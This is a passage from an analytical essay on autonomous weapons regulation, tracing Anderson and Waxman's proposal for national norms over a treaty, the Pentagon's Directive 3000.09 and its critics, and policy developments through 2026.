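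Anderson and Waxman were less confident than Schmitt and Thurnher, and their doubts support the objection more than they answer it. A 2011 British defense ministry paper had placed legal responsibility on the last person to issue the command for a specific activity. In a footnote, Anderson and Waxman doubted that this would work for fast systems whose reasoning is hard to see. Courts might excuse that person for relying on the machine's design. They might instead hold the person liable regardless of fault, but Anderson and Waxman wondered whether anyone would apply such a rule.

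In the same footnote, Anderson and Waxman warn that people under pressure tend to trust a machine's judgment over their own. Their example is an Iranian airliner that human operators shot down in "the early 1980s" after the Aegis air-defense system misidentified it. The American warship Vincennes actually shot down the airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Their explanation is also doubtful. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, who cite the Defense Department's investigation, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. This account is better supported, since Anderson and Waxman relied on Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*. It suggests that the crew would have done better to trust the computers more, at least about the altitude, though in both accounts human control failed to prevent the deaths.

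Another footnote contains a better answer to the objection. Anderson and Waxman knew of almost no case in which a court had held a commander liable for a proportionality judgment made in good faith. The exception was the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's recent judgment against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, which the appeals judges overturned in November 2012. They predicted that such challenges would become common once software helped to estimate civilian harm. Lawyers could demand the code and ask how its designers had set it, opening up the "black box of a commander's good faith discretion." A recorded calculation would give a court more to examine than a soldier's memory of the attack. But governments would have to hand over the code, and Anderson and Waxman expected them to keep programming details secret from their enemies.

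### Would war become too easy?

The last objection is that if the weapons work well, leaders will have less reason to avoid war. Anderson and Waxman answered that rejecting the weapons on these grounds would hold soldiers and civilians hostage, denying them an available protection to put pressure on political leaders. They added that critics already made the same objection to remotely piloted drones, and could make it to any technology that makes war less dangerous.

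The comparison with hostages is persuasive for a war that has already begun, because the leaders have already decided to fight and more people would die if they refused to use a more precise weapon. It is less persuasive for wars that have not started. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new weapon cuts civilian deaths from 1,000 to 500 per war, and that governments then fight three wars instead of one. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The people killed in the two additional wars were not hostages before, since the danger of the older weapons had protected them by discouraging governments from starting those wars. Some of those wars might be justified, for example to stop a massacre, so more war is not always worse. But the comparison doesn't settle whether better weapons would save lives overall, because that depends on how governments behave.

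The comparison with drones is a stronger reply. Sparrow believed robotic weapons would make war more likely, but agreed that this worry applied to remotely controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones. Remote control already keeps the pilot out of danger, so making the weapon autonomous adds little protection that might tempt a leader into war. It could still make war cheaper. Schmitt and Thurnher cited an estimate that operating one Predator drone took at least 55 people. An army that no longer needed most of them could fight in more places at once.

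## What did they propose instead of a treaty, and what became of it?

Anderson and Waxman defended autonomous weapons against these objections, but they called the dangers "very real" and wanted limits on what armies could build. Instead of a treaty, they wanted American standards for the weapons to grow into international norms, by which they meant widely held expectations about lawful or ethical conduct, not binding law.

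### From the laboratory to the arms market

Work on the standards would start inside the US government, with the rules of distinction and proportionality. Both already apply to every army, but neither specifies how well a machine must perform. Anderson and Waxman thought the accuracy required of a robot should depend on its intended use, the state of technology and how well non-autonomous weapons do the same job. Officials would also have to decide how much weight a robot should give civilian harm, which is partly an ethical choice.

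Lawyers would apply these standards while engineers were still designing the weapon. Suppose a company builds the peacekeepers' scout robot with sensors that detect gunfire but not bystanders. If lawyers first see the robot when it is finished, fixing this may mean replacing both hardware and software after the government has spent heavily on the project and perhaps staked its prestige on it. Anderson and Waxman feared that a review at that stage would become "justification at the back end." Early review is the strongest part of their proposal, because a country can do it without any other country's consent and it would help whether or not a treaty followed.

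The government would then announce its principles, perhaps through "directives by the Secretary of Defense," and explain from time to time the legal reasons for its decisions. It would disclose how it vets weapons, including the standards and measurements it uses. It would keep most test results secret but share them with allies, so that NATO members and technologically advanced Asian countries could agree on common standards with the United States. Later, and more speculatively, these countries might use the same standards to decide which weapons their companies could export.

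Anderson and Waxman expected norms to make it politically and diplomatically harder to build, sell or use weapons that fell short of them, so they did not rely on the goodwill of hostile governments. They also expected norms to help persuade the American officers and lawyers who would have to use or authorize the weapons.

Anderson and Waxman cited American policies on landmines and cluster munitions as models. In both cases, the government had announced its own standards while staying out of the treaty that banned the weapons. They admitted in a footnote that the United States had been responding to outside campaigns both times, whereas they now wanted it to act first. The precedents are also weak because a government can easily reverse a policy it has only announced. Under the 2008 policy, American forces were to stop using cluster munitions after 2018 if more than 1 percent of the bomblets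 failed to explode, but the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017.

### Secrecy, delay and a "weaker" alternative

Anderson and Waxman expected resistance from officials, who would rather say nothing than reveal what American weapons could do or help rivals copy them. They replied that if the United States did not explain its own standard, other governments and campaigners would set the standard instead. They also admitted that general principles might not persuade outsiders when the weapon's decisions are made in computer code, so they emphasized disclosing the vetting procedures. Knowing the procedure shows outsiders that somebody checked the weapon, but not how well it did, so a skeptical government would still have to take America's word for the result.

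Other officials might prefer to wait, to avoid restricting the country before anyone knew what the technology or the country's enemies would look like. Anderson and Waxman answered that engineers were already making important design decisions, and that norms take so long to form that waiting might leave too little time to establish them.

In a reply that Anderson and Waxman posted in December 2012, Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch compared their proposal with a ban and with a treaty requiring robots to obey the laws of war, and called it a "third, and weaker, alternative." He admired their idealism but did not believe Russian and Chinese generals would cooperate. Anderson and Waxman responded that only "a strong combination of power and principles" would stop someone like Assad, and that they were trying to promote both.

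Malinowski was right about the rivals. Anderson and Waxman doubted that the most dangerous states would obey a treaty, but gave little reason to think those states would respect nonbinding norms. Their proposal could still do some good if Russia and China ignored it, since American and allied weapons would go through better reviews. A treaty that only the United States and its allies obeyed could have a similar benefit, but they would have to give up the prohibited weapons while their rivals kept them.

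### What Directive 3000.09 required

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon used force, but it did not define "appropriate."

The scrutiny a weapon received depended on what it would do. Weapons that attacked only targets chosen by a person could use lethal force and still go through the ordinary approval process. Weapons that chose their own targets under human supervision could do the same if they only defended bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and did not select human targets. Unsupervised autonomous weapons could go through the ordinary process only if they used non-lethal means, such as electronic attack, against equipment.

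Anything else needed approval twice from two undersecretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before troops received the weapon. Before development, they had to confirm that the design allowed for human judgment, that realistic tests were planned, and that lawyers had done a preliminary review. They also had to confirm that the weapon would finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The second approval required a full legal review and evidence that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training worked in practice.

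Testing had to include enemies who adapt. Engineers also had to retest the weapon after changes, to make sure a software update had not damaged a safety feature. The military services had to certify that operators understood what the weapon could and could not do.

One provision of the directive covered jamming of the radio link, which leads to the removal of the last human in Anderson and Waxman's story of the scout robot. If an unmanned weapon that relied on a person to choose targets lost its link, it was not allowed to start choosing them itself. An army could still respond to jamming by making the robot autonomous, but it would have to seek approval for an autonomous weapon instead of treating the change as a technical repair. The directive therefore kept the two kinds of weapon separate at a point where Anderson and Waxman had expected the distinction to blur.

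### Approval and criticism

Anderson was delighted with the directive. Writing for himself and Waxman on The Volokh Conspiracy, he said that it "embraces the best approach," and predicted that this approach would prevail because it had no serious competition. The approach did not depend on predicting what machines could do, and he thought American practice would set an example for the few countries that both develop advanced weapons and take legal reviews seriously. This limits his prediction a good deal, because it leaves out the countries that worried Malinowski.

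In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson conceded that readers could see the word "appropriate" as either usefully flexible or "a weasel-word that can mean anything to anybody." He expected the real decisions to be made inside the Pentagon and in informal talks between governments. He thought Asian allies might matter more than NATO in those talks, because they were advanced in robotics, had more pressing defense concerns and were less open to pressure from campaigners than Western European governments.

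Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic welcomed the directive in April 2013 and called it in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, with possible waivers. They asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgment, and doubted that testing could predict how a weapon would behave against an enemy who adapts. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive most of the conditions for special approval, but not the legal review. The directive allowed sales abroad, did not cover the CIA, and was due to expire within ten years unless the Pentagon renewed it.

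Mark Gubrud, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was less inclined to see a moratorium. His *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men," but pointed out that it did not rule out lethal machines that target people. He took the separate guidelines for approving such weapons as a sign that approval would not be extraordinary. He also thought that machines fighting machines would create the strongest pressure for an arms race, so a policy that allowed such fighting would do little to prevent an arms race.

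Gubrud's reading fits the directive's text better. A moratorium stops development for a time, whereas the directive set out how officials could authorize it. The difference would be small if officials always refused, but the directive did not require them to.

The directive closely resembles what Anderson and Waxman had proposed, as Spencer Ackerman noticed at the time in Wired's Danger Room. He wrote that they should be pleased, and that lawyers could now argue about the meaning of "appropriate." But the resemblance does not show that the essay influenced the directive, since both drew on the American practice of weapons review, which could explain the similarity. In 2013, Anderson and Waxman cited the directive as an example of the kind of policy they wanted and claimed no credit for it. On Opinio Juris, Anderson recommended a July 2012 report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which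 advises the Pentagon, as background to the directive.

The directive also left out much of the proposal. It set no measure of how accurately a weapon must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and it did not commit the Pentagon to explaining its decisions publicly or agreeing on standards with allies. It left foreign sales to existing procedures.

### How the authors revised their proposal

In their 2013 Hoover paper, Anderson and Waxman adopted the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but kept their own distinction between automation and autonomy. They also widened their idea of norms to include binding rules as well as informal expectations.

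The most useful addition was a simple way to keep early weapons within the law. Designers could forbid a robot to fire, or require an operator's approval, whenever it detected a person within a set distance of the target. With the sniper in the occupied apartment building, the robot would hold fire without weighing civilian deaths against the value of stopping him. An army would give up some lawful attacks, and an enemy could exploit the rule by staying close to civilians. The robot would also have to detect people reliably. But the rule is much easier to program and test than a judgment of proportionality.

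Internationally, they suggested a process like the one that produced the Tallinn Manual, in which experts commissioned by a NATO research center set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Nongovernmental organizations would also have a role, pressing governments to disclose how they review weapons. The 2012 essay had presented such groups mainly as supporters of a treaty that Anderson and Waxman opposed.

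A year later, Anderson and Waxman wrote *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. The three still rejected a ban or a moratorium, but thought an international instrument was "probably needed eventually." It could be a treaty, a protocol to the CCW or a manual that governments endorsed. At a minimum, it would confirm that existing law and the duty to review weapons apply to autonomous systems. It might also specify what commanders must know before using an autonomous system, or require a way for humans to override it.

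This instrument would be the highest of three levels of regulation. Below it, each country would publish its general policies while keeping sensitive details secret, and armies and manufacturers would work out designs, tests and operating procedures. Anderson and Waxman wanted work to proceed on all three levels at once, but thought countries should agree informally on standards before they negotiated a treaty. Otherwise governments might commit themselves to rigid positions before they knew what they were regulating.

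By 2017, Anderson and Waxman accepted that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime," most likely a new CCW protocol, after military establishments had spent a long period developing common practices. In 2012, they had called ambitions for a multilateral treaty misguided, whether it would regulate the weapons or ban them. They still did not support a ban in 2017, but they no longer treated national norms as a complete substitute for a treaty. However, making a treaty wait until the leading military powers agree lets those powers prevent it by never agreeing.

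Anderson and Waxman were more hostile to "meaningful human control," a standard that had become popular in the Geneva talks. The United States could say its weapons already met the standard, while campaigners would take it to exclude every truly autonomous weapon. Other countries might endorse it while secretly building such weapons. Anderson and Waxman also objected to the principle itself. They thought the law should judge weapons by the harm they do, with no built-in preference for a human over a machine.

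The warning about ambiguity is sensible, but it also applies to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase whose flexibility Anderson had defended. The best reason to treat the two phrases differently is that Pentagon officials can decide what "appropriate" means for a particular weapon, while countries that sign a treaty may have nobody to settle what "meaningful" means. The objection to preferring humans is harder to reconcile with their praise for the directive, which required extra approval for weapons that select human targets. By 2014 they were defending a principle more permissive than the directive.

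### The directive after 2012

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. The new version still required "appropriate levels of human judgment" and review by senior officials, and it added a working group to help with those reviews. It also required weapons that use artificial intelligence to be consistent with the AI ethics principles the department adopted in 2020. By then the United States had kept the main elements of the policy for a decade, under three presidents.

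The United States also took the next step in the 2012 proposal. In February 2023 the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not binding and covers military AI in general. Governments that endorse it agree that they should check that their weapons are lawful, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and train the people who use them. By the end of 2024 more than 50 governments had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not Russia or China. NATO had already adopted its own principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, which closely resemble the Pentagon's.

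Allies have therefore adopted shared norms, largely on the American model. This is the proposal's clearest success, but the norms are very general. An army can endorse the declaration without accepting a specific limit on how often a robot may mistake a civilian for a soldier, and endorsement does not show that it has changed how it tests weapons. Anderson and Waxman had wanted allies to do much more, by comparing test results and agreeing on standards precise enough to guide engineers.

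Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to deploy autonomous systems faster. In 2023 it started Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected the program to hasten decisions about machines that kill. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI more quickly (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then created a manager position for unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*.

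The Pentagon's definitions were still in dispute that July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating them instead of starting again.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026) described as the military's twelfth combatant command in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service is to set up its own component. By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

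A new command does not by itself loosen the rules. Under the 2012 directive, combatant commanders could use autonomous weapons only as approved, and had to return to the senior reviewers before modifying them to do more. But those reviewers belong to the department that now wants the weapons quickly, and its leaders can rewrite the directive without asking Congress or any ally. In 2013 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic warned that voluntary restraint might not last once other countries began to deploy such weapons.
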